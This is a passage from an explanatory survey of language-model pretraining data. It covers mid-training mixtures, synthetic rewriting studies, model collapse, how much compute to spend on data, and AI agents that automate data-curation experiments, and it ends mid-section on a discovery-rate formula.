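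These results make it harder to divide progress between data and models. Training for ten epochs on Fang and colleagues' strictly filtered data worked only because they also changed the weight decay. A lab that adopts both the filter and the new weight decay could reasonably credit much of the improvement to either one.

### Saving the best text for the end

Many developers finish pretraining with a phase called mid-training, which uses a smaller and more carefully chosen mixture. One reason is that some useful data is scarce, and a small collection makes up a larger share of a shorter phase. The Olmo team had 10.7 billion tokens of mathematics problems and solutions from its previous model. A single pass over them would be 0.2 percent of the main run's 5.9 trillion tokens, but it is 10.7 percent of the 100 billion tokens in mid-training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the paper on the previous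 model, describes repeating this collection twice in a 100-billion-token phase and four times in a 300-billion-token phase.

The other reason is the learning rate, which sets how far the training program moves the parameters after each batch. Developers usually keep it high for much of the run and lower it toward the end, so that the model settles instead of shifting with each new batch. According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), they commonly add the best text while the rate is falling fast. No later pretraining overwrites what the model learns then.

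If the learning rate is already too low when new text is added, the model can't learn much from it. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two schedules, with and without more curated text in the last 10 percent of training. The extra text helped when the rate stayed high until that point and then dropped, but slightly hurt when the rate had been falling gradually throughout the run. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports a similar pattern from 19 sets of runs. The best results came from keeping the rate high until the last 10 to 40 percent of mid-training, then lowering it over the rest of that phase.

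Olmo 3's mid-training mixture is about 27 percent web pages, 20 percent code, 19 percent mathematics and 14 percent questions and answers. The rest is mostly worked reasoning, instructions with answers, and PDFs. Language models wrote or rewrote much of this text. The main run for the larger Olmo 3, which has 32 billion parameters, took about 45 days, and mid-training took about a day and a half.

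In the 7-billion-parameter model, mid-training raised the mathematics score from 23.5 to 59.8, the code score from 19.8 to 31.9 and MMLU from 62.3 to 66.9. Lowering the learning rate can improve scores by itself, so a before-and-after comparison doesn't show how much the text contributed. The team also tried two lopsided mixtures for 100 billion tokens each, and these give a better test of the text's contribution.

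| Mid-training mixture | Mathematics | Code | Science questions | Other multiple choice | Short written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mathematics, code or reasoning | 27.5 | 11.9 | 66.3 | 78.1 | 72.5 |
| No question-and-answer or instruction text | 60.8 | 35.6 | 62.5 | 69.6 | 65.9 |
| Final mixture | 57.3 | 31.2 | 66.4 | 77.4 | 73.1 |

Mid-training without the technical text left mathematics scores close to where they had been after the main run, so nearly all of the mathematics gain came from the choice of text. The table also shows a trade-off between skills, with the most technical mixture scoring 3.5 points higher than the final one in mathematics but 7.8 points lower on multiple-choice questions outside science.

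Some of the mathematics gain is specific to the tests used during development. The team generated part of the text from the training problems of MATH, one of the three benchmarks in the mathematics score, and made another part to improve results on GSM8K, also one of the three. They searched the mixture for benchmark questions and removed those they found. On a mathematics test they set aside until the model was finished, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored 23.7 and OLMo 2 scored 16.2. This 7.5-point gain is smaller than the 13-point gain on the tests that guided development.

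For the 32-billion-parameter model, some of the gain came from a change in method, which was to run mid-training twice and average the parameters of the two resulting models. The two models scored 66.8 and 65.4 in mathematics, and the averaged model scored 69.7.

*ArchSpace* (2026) reports that mid-training raised the average score, excluding code, from 27.9 to 46.3 with one model architecture and from 26.2 to 40.5 with another. These gains were much larger than the difference between the two architectures, although both are recent designs and an older one might have lagged further behind.

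Olmo 3 then goes through one more stage, which increases the amount of text it can handle at once from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens. About a third of the training text in this stage comes from long documents, mainly scientific PDFs, and the rest comes from the mid-training mixture. In an early test, scores on ordinary tasks fell by 2.5 points when long documents made up two-thirds of the text, and by 0.8 points when they made up about a third. Even with the smaller share, the 7-billion-parameter model's mathematics score fell from 59.8 to 54.4.

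## Writing new training text with language models

Developers who run short of good text can repeat what they have, but a model learns less from each extra pass. They can also have a language model write more good text, which is called synthetic data. The model that writes it is called the generator. In Su and colleagues' Nemotron-CC corpus, a generator wrote 1.9 trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens.

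### Rewriting, questions and textbooks

Most synthetic pretraining text starts from a web page. The generator restates the page, perhaps in the style of an encyclopedia, or turns it into questions and answers. A developer can also start from a list of topics, and the generator then writes textbook chapters or exercises using only what it learned in its own training. The table shows what each method might do with a paragraph from the compound-interest tutorial. All the text in it is invented.

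| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Web page | OK so nobody tells you this!! Put $1,000 in at 5% and just LEAVE it. Ten years later it's not $1,500, it's about $1,629, bc your interest earns interest too. Click for our top 10 savings accounts |
| Rewritten page | Compound interest is interest on both a deposit and the interest it has already earned. At 5 percent a year, $1,000 grows to about $1,629 in ten years. Without compounding, it would grow to $1,500. |
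| Questions and answers | How much is $1,000 worth after ten years at 5 percent, compounded yearly? About $1,629. Why is it more than $1,500? Each year's interest also earns interest. |
| Exercise from the topic alone | Maria deposits $2,000 at 3 percent, compounded yearly. How much does she have after two years? She has $2,060 after one year and $2,121.80 after two. |

The rewritten page and the questions keep the original page's facts and leave out its advertisement. The exercise uses nothing from the page, so its accuracy depends entirely on the language model that wrote it.

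Su and colleagues used Mistral NeMo, a model with 12 billion parameters, to remove errors and clutter from 403 billion tokens of low-rated pages by rewriting them in the style of Wikipedia. The high-rated pages were already well written, but the team wanted more text with the same knowledge, so they had the model rework 451 billion tokens of these pages using five instructions, including one to write questions and answers and another to list facts. This produced 1.5 trillion tokens. The model left out detail when inputs were long, so the team first cut the pages into segments. Afterward they deleted stock openings such as "Here is a paraphrased version:" and discarded very short outputs.

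Some newer projects generate whole research sessions. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes using a language model to expand 1 million search queries into 3.8 million. An agent then searched the pretraining corpus and wrote answers based on what it read. The developers used the resulting conversations in mid-training.

### From phi-1 to rewriting the web

Microsoft's phi-1, a small coding model from 2023, made the textbook method famous. Microsoft trained it on filtered code and on textbooks and exercises written by a larger model. According to *BeyondWeb* (2025), a study by the data company DatologyAI, the phi models outperformed models up to ten times their size. But the method needs a generator that can write accurately about the subject, and such generators are expensive to run. Cosmopedia, an open collection in the same style, has only about 27 billion tokens.

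*Rephrasing the Web* (2024) introduced WRAP, which rewrites existing web pages. Because the page supplies the facts, a smaller model can do the rewriting. In one test, adding questions and answers to the training text of a 1.3-billion-parameter model raised scores by about 2 percent on specialized knowledge and 2.5 percent on general understanding. The paper attributes part of WRAP's benefit to format, because pretraining has already trained the model to answer questions. The improvement remained when the test included worked examples, which suggests that format wasn't the whole explanation.

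By 2025, rewriting had become the usual approach. *BeyondWeb* lists Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers had reported using or benefiting from it.

### Rewritten text against real text

To test their synthetic text, Su and colleagues trained two pairs of 8-billion-parameter models, each model on 1 trillion tokens. In the first pair, replacing low-rated pages with rewritten versions raised the average score over ten benchmarks from 52.5 to 54.0 but lowered the MMLU score from 48.2 to 47.1. In the second pair, one model trained on the high-rated pages eight times, while the other trained on them four times and on synthetic versions for the rest. The synthetic versions raised the average from 55.8 to 56.7 and hardly changed the MMLU score. These gains are modest and come from one run per mixture. The team suspects that the rewriting introduced some false information,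 but did not check the rewritten text against the originals.

Moonshot AI's 2025 report on Kimi K2, a large open model, describes a similar comparison. A model answered more factual questions correctly after training once on each of ten rewritten versions of a text than after training ten times on the original.

*BeyondWeb* reports larger gains. DatologyAI trained 1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens. About half of the tokens came from the same kind of good web text, and DatologyAI varied the other half.

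| Other half of the training text | Average over 14 tests |
|---|---|
| The same web text again | 45.5 |
| More web text of the same quality | 46.2 |
| Summaries of the web text | 46.7 |
| Cosmopedia's textbooks and stories | 47.1 |
| Rewritten low-quality pages | 48.6 |
| Rewritten versions of the same web text | 49.2 |

DatologyAI's paper reports that rewriting pages already in the training data improved the model more than adding new pages of equal quality, and that even rewritten poor pages helped more than new good ones. If this holds, it would matter a great deal to a developer who is running out of text. But DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has an interest in the result, and its paper does not disclose all the instructions used to produce its best results.

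DatologyAI's best-known figure is that an 8-billion-parameter model trained on its synthetic mixture needed 7.7 times fewer tokens than one trained on RedPajama, a web corpus with minimal curation. But DatologyAI rewrote pages it had selected from DCLM's corpus, which is much cleaner than RedPajama, so the figure reflects filtering as well as rewriting. The model needed 2.7 times fewer tokens than one trained on Nemotron-CC's synthetic text, a stronger competitor.

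*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026), the largest open study that year, compares many methods under the same conditions. The researchers generated over a trillion tokens and trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens each, usually half synthetic text and half web text that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated highly. Among models trained only on web text, those trained on DCLM scored best, averaging 13.8 over 12 benchmarks.

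Most existing rewriting instructions did no better than that. Rewriting in the style of Wikipedia scored 13.1, and rewriting as varied questions and answers scored 14.6. Four new instructions, which turned pages into tutorials, FAQs, tables with a question, or math problems, scored between 14.3 and 15.3. The choice of instruction therefore mattered more than the decision to rewrite. The team used its four formats to build FinePhrase, an open corpus of 486 billion tokens.

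The study also tested whether rewriting can make low-rated pages useful for training. Training on the highly rated web text alone gave a score of 11.8. Replacing half of that text with tutorials made from the lowest-rated pages raised the score to 13.0, and using tutorials made from the highly rated pages raised it to 14.3. So filtering still helps when a developer plans to rewrite pages, but rewriting can also make pages that fail the filter useful.

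### The best share of synthetic text

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They tested rewritten pages, questions and answers, and textbooks, all generated by a 7-billion-parameter model, and measured loss on varied human-written text.

Rewritten pages alone were no better than ordinary web pages, and textbooks alone were clearly worse. A mixture of one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds web pages did much better than either alone, reaching the same loss 5 to 10 times faster in long runs. As with DatologyAI's 7.7 figure, the baseline was weak. Here it was Common Crawl text with no quality filtering.

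In a finer search, the best share of rewritten text came out at about 30 percent. The search tested mixtures with 20 and 50 percent synthetic text but none in between, so the true optimum could be well above or below 30 percent. Textbooks worked best in much smaller amounts, often below 5 percent for small models and short runs.

Niklaus and colleagues got a very different answer. They tested shares of synthetic text from 10 to 90 percent in steps of ten, and scores were highest between 60 and 80 percent. The most likely explanation is that the two teams measured different kinds of quality. Kang and colleagues measured how well a model predicts ordinary writing, which it learns best from ordinary writing. Niklaus and colleagues used benchmarks that consist mostly of questions, and their synthetic text is full of questions.

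Their detailed results support this. With the mathematics instruction, the average score was 1.5 points higher than with DCLM. About 0.9 of those points came from one test, SQuAD, which asks questions about a short passage. Scores fell on HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of common sense. Raising the share of synthetic text from zero to 10 percent gave about two-thirds of the largest gain, as one might expect if the model was partly learning how to answer questions of this kind. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing better data with text that matches the benchmarks' format.

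Format can't explain all the gains from synthetic text, since Kang and colleagues found gains on ordinary text too. But a developer choosing how much synthetic text to use should first decide what the model is for. In both studies, mixtures of real and synthetic text beat synthetic text alone, though with the mathematics instruction the difference was only 0.1 points. *It's All Training* (2026) nevertheless proposes a recipe with no real text.

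### How much comes from the generator

Synthetic data might improve a model only by passing on knowledge that somebody else's model already had. This is true almost by definition when a model writes textbooks from a list of topics, because it has to supply the facts itself. When a model rewrites an existing page, the facts should come from the page, and several experiments suggest that they mostly do.

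Beyond a modest size, larger generators don't write better training text, which suggests that the text's quality doesn't depend mainly on the generator's knowledge. Niklaus and colleagues got a score of 15.3 with text from a 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 and 14.8 with text from the 27-billion-parameter version. Kang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 worked better than the 3-billion version, but the 70-billion version was no better than the 8-billion one. DatologyAI compared four generators from different developers, and the one with the lowest benchmark scores wrote the most useful text.

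The trained model can also be larger than the generator. A 6.2-billion-parameter model gained 5.2 points when tables and questions generated by the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 replaced half its web text. Runs with different random seeds varied by less than half a point.

Niklaus and colleagues asked two language models of similar size, SmolLM2 and Qwen 3, to write mathematics problems for use as training text. Models trained on SmolLM2's text did better, even though it followed the instruction less closely and made more errors. Of SmolLM2's outputs, 23 percent contained no digits, and only 57 percent of its equations were correct. One of its "problems", based on a page about the architect Paul Revere Williams, asked who he was. Qwen 3 followed the instruction almost perfectly and got 79 percent of its equations right. Niklaus and colleagues attribute the worse results from Qwen 3's text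 to repetition, since 7,619 of 10,000 outputs began with the same ten characters. Variety in training text may well matter more than how closely the text follows the instruction. But the benchmarks included only one mathematics test, on which these small models did poorly, so the experiment had little chance of detecting harm from incorrect equations.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, used a stricter measure, the loss on ordinary web text. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on only 200 million tokens of real text, plus 32 rewrites of each document by Llama 3.1 8B. The rewrites lowered the loss from 3.55 to 3.41, which matches the effect of having 1.48 times as much real text. Joining all the versions of a document into one long document, with the original at the end, raised that figure to 1.64. Splitting each document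 and inserting generated explanations of how one part leads to the next raised it to 1.80.

The concern that the small model benefits from the rewriter's knowledge is especially strong here, because Llama 3.1 trained on 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times as many as the small model. In an earlier experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model partly on text from another model of the same size, which had learned only from the same 200 million tokens. The resulting model had a loss of 3.44 and achieved about four-fifths of the improvement from rewriting without any outside knowledge.

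Rewritten text and text from a same-size model may help for different reasons. When the team averaged the predictions of several models, rewriting still gave an additional gain, while text from a same-size model did not. All the rewriting studies used a post-trained generator, so its text may help a model learn skills, such as how to explain or ask a good question, even when it adds no facts. Niklaus and colleagues think SmolLM2 did well partly because its fine-tuning included rewriting tasks.

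### Counting the generator's compute

Published compute multipliers for synthetic data usually include only the final training run. By the rule of thumb from the first section, training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, and running a model takes about 2. If the generator is the same size as the model in training, and each rewritten page is as long as the original, reading and writing add 4 operations per parameter to the 6 for training, so each synthetic token takes two-thirds more compute than a real one. With a 1.7-billion-parameter generator and a 70-billion-parameter model, the extra compute is under 2 percent.

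Nemotron-CC falls between these cases. Its generator processed about 2.7 trillion input tokens and produced 1.9 trillion, which would take about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOPs. The team's longest training run, for an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOPs. Generating the synthetic text added about 15 percent to the compute for that run, and many later models can be trained on the same corpus. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026), which covers energy use in post-training, describes the same kind of reuse, in which one generated dataset is used for models of several sizes.

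These figures exclude the compute used to train the generator. The omission is reasonable if a suitable open model already exists, but it can make a measured efficiency gain misleading. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a smaller copy of BERT that kept 97 percent of its capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. Anyone starting from nothing would have had to train BERT first, bringing the total to 103 percent of BERT's training compute. The 3 percent figure is correct for training one more model, but it understates how much compute the field needed to reach that level of capability.

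*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) is unusual in counting the compute used to train the generator, run it and train the final model. The paper justifies the moderate extra compute on the grounds that its models have little real text to train on and would gain little from repeating it more. For a 1.1-billion-parameter model, its method beat repetition by 4.1 points, and by 3.7 points after fine-tuning on instructions.

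### Model collapse

Models now write a good deal of the web, so future models will train partly on the output of earlier ones. In 2023 Shumailov and colleagues described what happens when this goes on for many generations and called it model collapse. Rare material disappears first. If a phrase makes up one in a million tokens and a model generates a million tokens, the phrase has a 37 percent chance of never appearing, in which case the next model, trained only on that text, can't learn it.

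In the starkest version of the experiment, each generation's output replaces the text before it. A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose every "model" is just an estimate of an average, made from n samples, and the next model's samples come from that estimate. The first estimate has an error with variance v. Each later one inherits the error and adds another of the same size, so after k generations the variance is

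k × v

Now suppose that each generation adds its samples to the pool and the real data stays in. The second batch is half the pool, so its new error counts half as much, and the variance it adds is a quarter of v. The third batch adds a ninth. The total is

v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²)

which never exceeds 1.65v. After 100 generations, the variance is 100 times the original if the data is replaced and 1.63 times if it is kept.

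Gerstgrasser and colleagues made this reply in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They proved a similar bound for linear regression and found the same pattern in experiments with small language models. Loss rose when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but not when it was added to that data. Accumulation is closer to practice, because old releases of Common Crawl are kept. But the pool of data grows with every generation, and so does the compute needed to train on all of it. Developers must also keep human text in the mixture, which is harder with pages collected after language models became common.

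Other theoretical work predicted that synthetic text would do harm after even one round of training, and even if it made up only 1 percent of the data. Kang and colleagues tested a single round at a much larger scale and found no such harm from mixtures with rewritten web pages, but generated textbooks often raised the loss, especially in short runs. This may be because rewritten pages keep some of the web's variety, while the textbooks' variety comes only from the generator.

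A language model that rewrites a document can add mistakes or leave out unusual details, and Qwen 3's identical openings show how much variety it can remove in a single round. Morcos (2026), who runs DatologyAI, therefore went too far in *Data Quality is the Compute Multiplier* by telling an industry conference that rewriting avoids model collapse altogether because all the information comes from the source document. The evidence supports rewriting alongside real text, but there is little evidence about the effects of many rounds of rewriting.

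### Spending most of the compute on data

If a generator can turn compute into better text, a project could reasonably use less compute for its final training run. Idahl argues in *Open LLM Projects Should Allocate More Compute for Data Than Training* that open projects should devote at least 80 percent of their compute to data work, which includes filtering, rewriting and generating text. A longer version, *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* (February 2026), sets out the calculation.

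Suppose a project would need compute C with ordinary data, and better data has a multiplier of m. The final run then needs only C/m, which leaves C − C/m for the data. As a share of the original budget, that is

1 − 1/m

Idahl finds multipliers of 6 to 9 in several projects. These multipliers give 83 to 89 percent, and Idahl recommends 80 percent as a cautious figure.

The algebra is correct, but the formula gives the most a project can spend on data without losing anything. With a multiplier of 6, a project that spent 83 percent of its budget on data would end up with the same model for the same total cost. At 80 percent, the final run has a fifth of the budget and is worth only 1.2 times the original run.

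The best share depends on how the multiplier grows as more compute goes to data. If a project uses a share a of its compute on data and gets a multiplier of m(a), its run is worth (1 − a) × m(a) times the original. Idahl's own example points to a small share. All the work on FineWeb-Edu took about 80,000 GPU-hours, or 1.6 percent of a 5-million-hour training run, and the article gives it a multiplier of 7.9. A project that stopped there would have a run worth 7.8 times the original. Raising the share to 80 percent would cut the final run to about a fifth of its size, so the multiplier would have to reach 39 to match that 7.8.

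The rewriting studies don't suggest that extra compute brings gains like that. In the experiments by Niklaus and colleagues, moving to a generator of 12 or 27 billion parameters took 5 to 10 times as much GPU time and usually lowered the scores. Generating a large volume of text needn't take very much compute either. FinePhrase took about 14,700 GPU-hours. At that rate, 8 trillion synthetic tokens would take about 240,000 GPU-hours, or 5 percent of Idahl's 5-million-hour run. Arcee AI, however, needed over a million GPU-hours to generate roughly that many synthetic tokens for its Trinity models.

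The multipliers are also high because the baselines are weak. DatologyAI's multiplier falls from 7.7 to 2.7 when the baseline is better synthetic text, which lowers the break-even share from 87 to 63 percent. Olmo 3's multiplier of 6 comes from comparing its token count with that of Qwen 3, which has a different recipe. SYNTH, a fully synthetic corpus, has the highest multipliers listed, at 10 to 50. It scored 10.0 in tests by Niklaus and colleagues, well below DCLM's 13.8, although those tests may not suit a corpus designed for reasoning. A new project can download DCLM or FinePhrase for free, so the relevant baseline is the best free corpus.

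Idahl also argues that a good corpus outlasts the models trained on it, which is a strong reason to spend more on data in total. If three models use the same corpus, the break-even spending on data triples, but its share of total spending stays the same because there are three training runs to pay for. When the corpus is public, most projects that benefit pay nothing for it.

The proposal makes the most sense for small projects, because developing a filter or a rewriting method takes about the same amount of compute whatever the size of the final run. If that work took 80,000 GPU-hours, it would use 80 percent of the total compute in a project whose final run takes 20,000.

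## How a data choice is tested, and how far AI can do the testing

Developers can rarely tell by reasoning alone which filter, mixture or rewriting instruction is best, so they train small models on each option and compare the results. Each experiment produces a numerical score, which makes the work well suited to AI agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out a task over many steps.

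### One experiment from start to finish

Suppose a team keeps the top 10 percent of web pages by classifier score and suspects that keeping the top 20 percent would train a better model. The team applies both cutoffs to the same pages, draws 100 billion tokens from each resulting corpus, and trains three 1-billion-parameter models on each with the same recipe. Each of the three uses a different random seed, a number that determines the model's starting parameters and the order of the text. The team then tests all six models on the same ten benchmarks.

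Say the looser cutoff averages 53.4 and the stricter one 52.5. Whether the team should believe this 0.9-point gap depends on how much scores vary between runs that differ only in their seeds. If that variation has a standard deviation of s and each corpus gets n runs, the standard error of the gap is

s × √(2/n)

Li and colleagues' study of extractors measured an s of at least 0.7 points for models of about this size. If s is 0.7, three runs per corpus give a standard error of 0.57, and chance alone would produce a gap of 0.9 or more about one time in nine. Five runs per corpus would make the gap twice its standard error, but a gap half as large would need about 20 runs per corpus to reach the same ratio. The team might choose the looser cutoff anyway, because it supplies twice as much text and shows no sign of harm.

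Each run takes 6 × 10⁹ × 10¹¹ = 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs by the rule of six, and the six runs together take 3.6 × 10²¹. One H100 chip working at half its peak speed would need about two weeks per run. At $2.50 an hour, the whole experiment would cost about $5,000.

That is 3 percent of the compute for DCLM's 7-billion-parameter model. A lab planning a run of 10²⁷ FLOPs could do nearly 2,800 such experiments with 1 percent of that compute. Using models with 150 million parameters and the same ratio of tokens to parameters would cut the compute per experiment another 44-fold.

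### How well small tests predict larger ones

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, measured how often small tests lead to the right choice of corpus. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 corpora with three seeds each. Training the 1,050 models took about 820,000 H100-hours. The corpora included C4, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline, and variants with different filters, deduplication or mixtures.

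The team took the average scores at 1 billion parameters as the correct ranking. Models with 150 million parameters, which need about 2 percent as much compute, ranked roughly 80 percent of corpus pairs correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The 25 corpora form 300 pairs, so about 60 were ranked incorrectly.

The mistakes are presumably in pairs with similar scores, where choosing the worse option makes little difference. But a team that already has a good corpus mostly compares close variants of it, so it could easily be wrong more than 20 percent of the time.

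Some developers train models of several sizes on each corpus and extrapolate the trend. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of this method, and none did better than ranking the corpora at a single size with the same compute. In principle, extrapolation can predict that one corpus will overtake another as models grow, which a test at one size can't do. The trends often crossed, but the team found it hard to separate real crossings from noise.

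The study's largest models have 1 billion parameters and used less than a millionth of the compute of the largest current runs. The ranking of data choices can change a great deal over such a range. In experiments by Mohri and colleagues, unfiltered web text was the worst choice at small compute budgets and the best at large ones.

### Benchmarks that are too noisy

A benchmark can help choose between corpora only if the corpora differ on it by more than chance. Magnusson and colleagues compared two quantities for each benchmark. The noise is the standard deviation of scores across seeds, and the spread is the standard deviation of average scores across corpora. If both follow bell curves and each corpus gets one run, the share of pairs in the right order is

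1/2 + arctan(spread/noise)/π

The test gets 75 percent of pairs right when the spread equals the noise, 90 percent when the spread is three times the noise, and 60 percent when it is a third of the noise.

In *DataDecide*, MMLU worked well because its scores varied little between seeds, and ARC-Easy worked well because its scores varied widely between corpora. ARC-Easy gave reliable rankings with about a hundred-thousandth of the full compute, while HellaSwag needed far more. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, gave useful rankings only from partly trained versions of the 1-billion-parameter models themselves.

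A benchmark scored by accuracy is also useless for comparing small models that fail nearly every question. Suppose training on one corpus instead of another raises the probability that a model gives the correct answer from 5 to 15 percent, while a wrong answer stays at 40 percent. Accuracy counts both models as wrong, but the probability shows the improvement. Using probabilities instead of accuracy with small models raised the share of correct choices between corpora on two coding benchmarks from about chance to 80 percent, but didn't help with mathematics. On five benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, using probabilities identified the better corpus in more than 80 percent of pairs with 0.01 percent of the full compute, about what a 10-million-parameter model needs.

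These results suggest that a team that keeps only the benchmarks that work at small scale will tend to choose data that helps with school science and general knowledge, and may learn little about how its data affects performance on longer or harder tasks.

### Rankings that change with the learning rate

These experiments use a fixed training recipe to make comparisons fair, but the results can be misleading. At many companies, a data team picks the corpus and a separate training team then tunes the settings for it, so the corpus that did best under the test's settings may not be the best after tuning.

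Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found a case in which a slightly higher learning rate reversed the ranking of two datasets. They trained 125-million-parameter models on DCLM's corpus and on a more strictly deduplicated version of it. At the lower of two ordinary learning rates, the original corpus gave a lower loss and better benchmark scores. At the higher rate, the stricter version did better on both.

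They explain this with a single training step. To a good approximation, a step with learning rate η lowers the loss on the test text by

aη − bη²

Here a measures how well the direction of the step suits the test text, and b measures how much a large step overshoots. If a is 10 and b is 30 for one corpus, and a is 9 and b is 15 for another, the first corpus lowers the loss more at η = 0.05 (0.425 versus 0.413), but the second lowers it more at η = 0.1 (0.75 versus 0.70).

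When the learning rate η is tiny, the second term hardly matters, so Wang and colleagues recommend testing corpora at a very low learning rate. They ranked 23 corpora using 125-million-parameter models and compared that ranking with one from 1-billion-parameter models tuned separately for each corpus. The two rankings disagreed badly when the small models used a standard learning rate, but the rank correlation was above 0.95 when the rate was at least 30 times lower.

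That correlation is for loss on the Pile, an older corpus of mixed sources. Because *a* mostly reflects how similar the training text is to the test text, the method measures quality as fit to that test text. The result is weaker evidence for a team that cares mainly about benchmark scores.

### Agents that search for filters

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, says that many past improvements in pretraining corpora look like ones automated researchers could find by training models on different data and comparing the results. The search for FineWeb's filtering rules partly fits this description. If Greenblatt is right, the kind of progress that has come from better data could speed up a great deal once AI runs these experiments.

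Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test so far in *AutoData*. They gave agents ClimbMix, a 400-billion-token filtered web corpus from NVIDIA, and told them to choose the best 2.6 percent of its documents. The agents had data on each document, such as its length, topic, variety of wording and predictability. Each agent wrote a program to select documents. The system then trained four 125-million-parameter models on a sample of the selected documents, for about 10 minutes each, and the agent used the scores to revise its program.

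Agents based on three language models wrote 1,200 programs in all. By the rule of six, the 4,800 training runs took about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOPs, less than half as many as the six-run experiment above.

The team then trained larger models on the best selections and on selections made by human-designed methods. The table shows results at 1.3 billion parameters, averaged over three runs. Loss is in bits per byte of text. A score of 0 on the 22 tests is equivalent to guessing.

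| How documents were chosen | Loss | Average over 22 tests |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.7055 | 26.1 |
| DCLM's type of classifier | 0.7499 | 24.7 |
| Medium predictability | 0.7267 | 25.4 |
| *RegMix* | 0.7124 | 25.7 |
| Agent aiming for low loss | 0.7065 | 26.5 |
| Agent aiming for high scores | 0.7064 | 27.3 |

The agents beat every method designed by people, but so did random selection. NVIDIA had already filtered ClimbMix, so a random sample of it also reflects human choices and is a stronger competitor than those methods. The best agent beat that sample by 1.2 points, about one and a half standard errors. Random selection had the lowest loss, but the test text also came from ClimbMix, which a random sample resembles. At 125 million parameters, the model size at which the agents searched, the agent aiming for low loss had a small lead over random selection.

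Both winning programs take a third to a half of their documents at random and add some randomness to the choice of the rest. The agents seem to have found that choosing documents strictly by rank removes too much variety.

Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, studied how agents search, mainly by having them choose 10,000 of 665,000 examples for fine-tuning a model that answers questions about images. Agents had ten attempts per session, and fewer than ten of more than 500 attempts crashed because of the agent. The best agent, Claude Code, averaged 33.7 on eight benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for random selection and 33.3 and 33.2 for the two published methods. But the agent's figure uses the best of ten attempts. Taking the best of ten random selections raised the random score by 0.6, to 32.5, so the agent's lead over the published methods could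 be luck.

The agents mostly made small changes, such as adjusting the share of each source, the minimum length of an answer or even the random seed. In one session, only the first two of ten attempts tried a new type of strategy. Giving the agents research papers didn't change this. When Kang and colleagues required every attempt to cite a published method, implement it and adapt it, an agent combined two methods and beat the published results with a tenth as much data.

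### Choosing the next experiment

Running these experiments also requires deciding what to try next and when to believe a result. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this skill separately from programming, using eight AI research tasks that include curating pretraining data. The model being tested describes each experiment, and a second model, the same in every test, writes and runs the code. Computing is limited to 40 hours on one H100.

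Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt on each task was used for comparison. A model that matches the expert's final score in 20 GPU-hours instead of 40 has a multiplier of 2. This multiplier counts compute used for experiments, unlike the multiplier of a better corpus, which counts compute saved in training.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months. The 2.3 is an average over tasks whose multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude, so it is weak evidence about data curation in particular.

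The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real. The strongest experts measured the variation between identical runs first, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with another seed. This weakness matters more as agents run more trials. If an agent tests 200 equally good filters once each, luck will put the best score about 2.7 standard deviations above the average.

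Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions. Most of the strongest ones combined published methods, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. The human experts' submissions didn't either. This may be a mild limitation for data work, since most of the filters and mixtures in current corpora also combine known parts.

### The speedup at Anthropic

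Tasks on a single chip may not reflect work inside a frontier lab. The best outside evidence about that work is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, had staff at the company for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

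METR's central estimate is 1.9, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. But it reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

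Bot Mutiny notes that the assessment gives no separate figures for stages of training, so it doesn't show how much of the speedup came from data work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, so the public can't check much of the conclusion.

### Limits on automated data research

Agents can write filters quickly, but someone still has to train models to test them. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labor and compute for experiments matter equally:

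rate of discovery ∝ √(labor × experiment compute)

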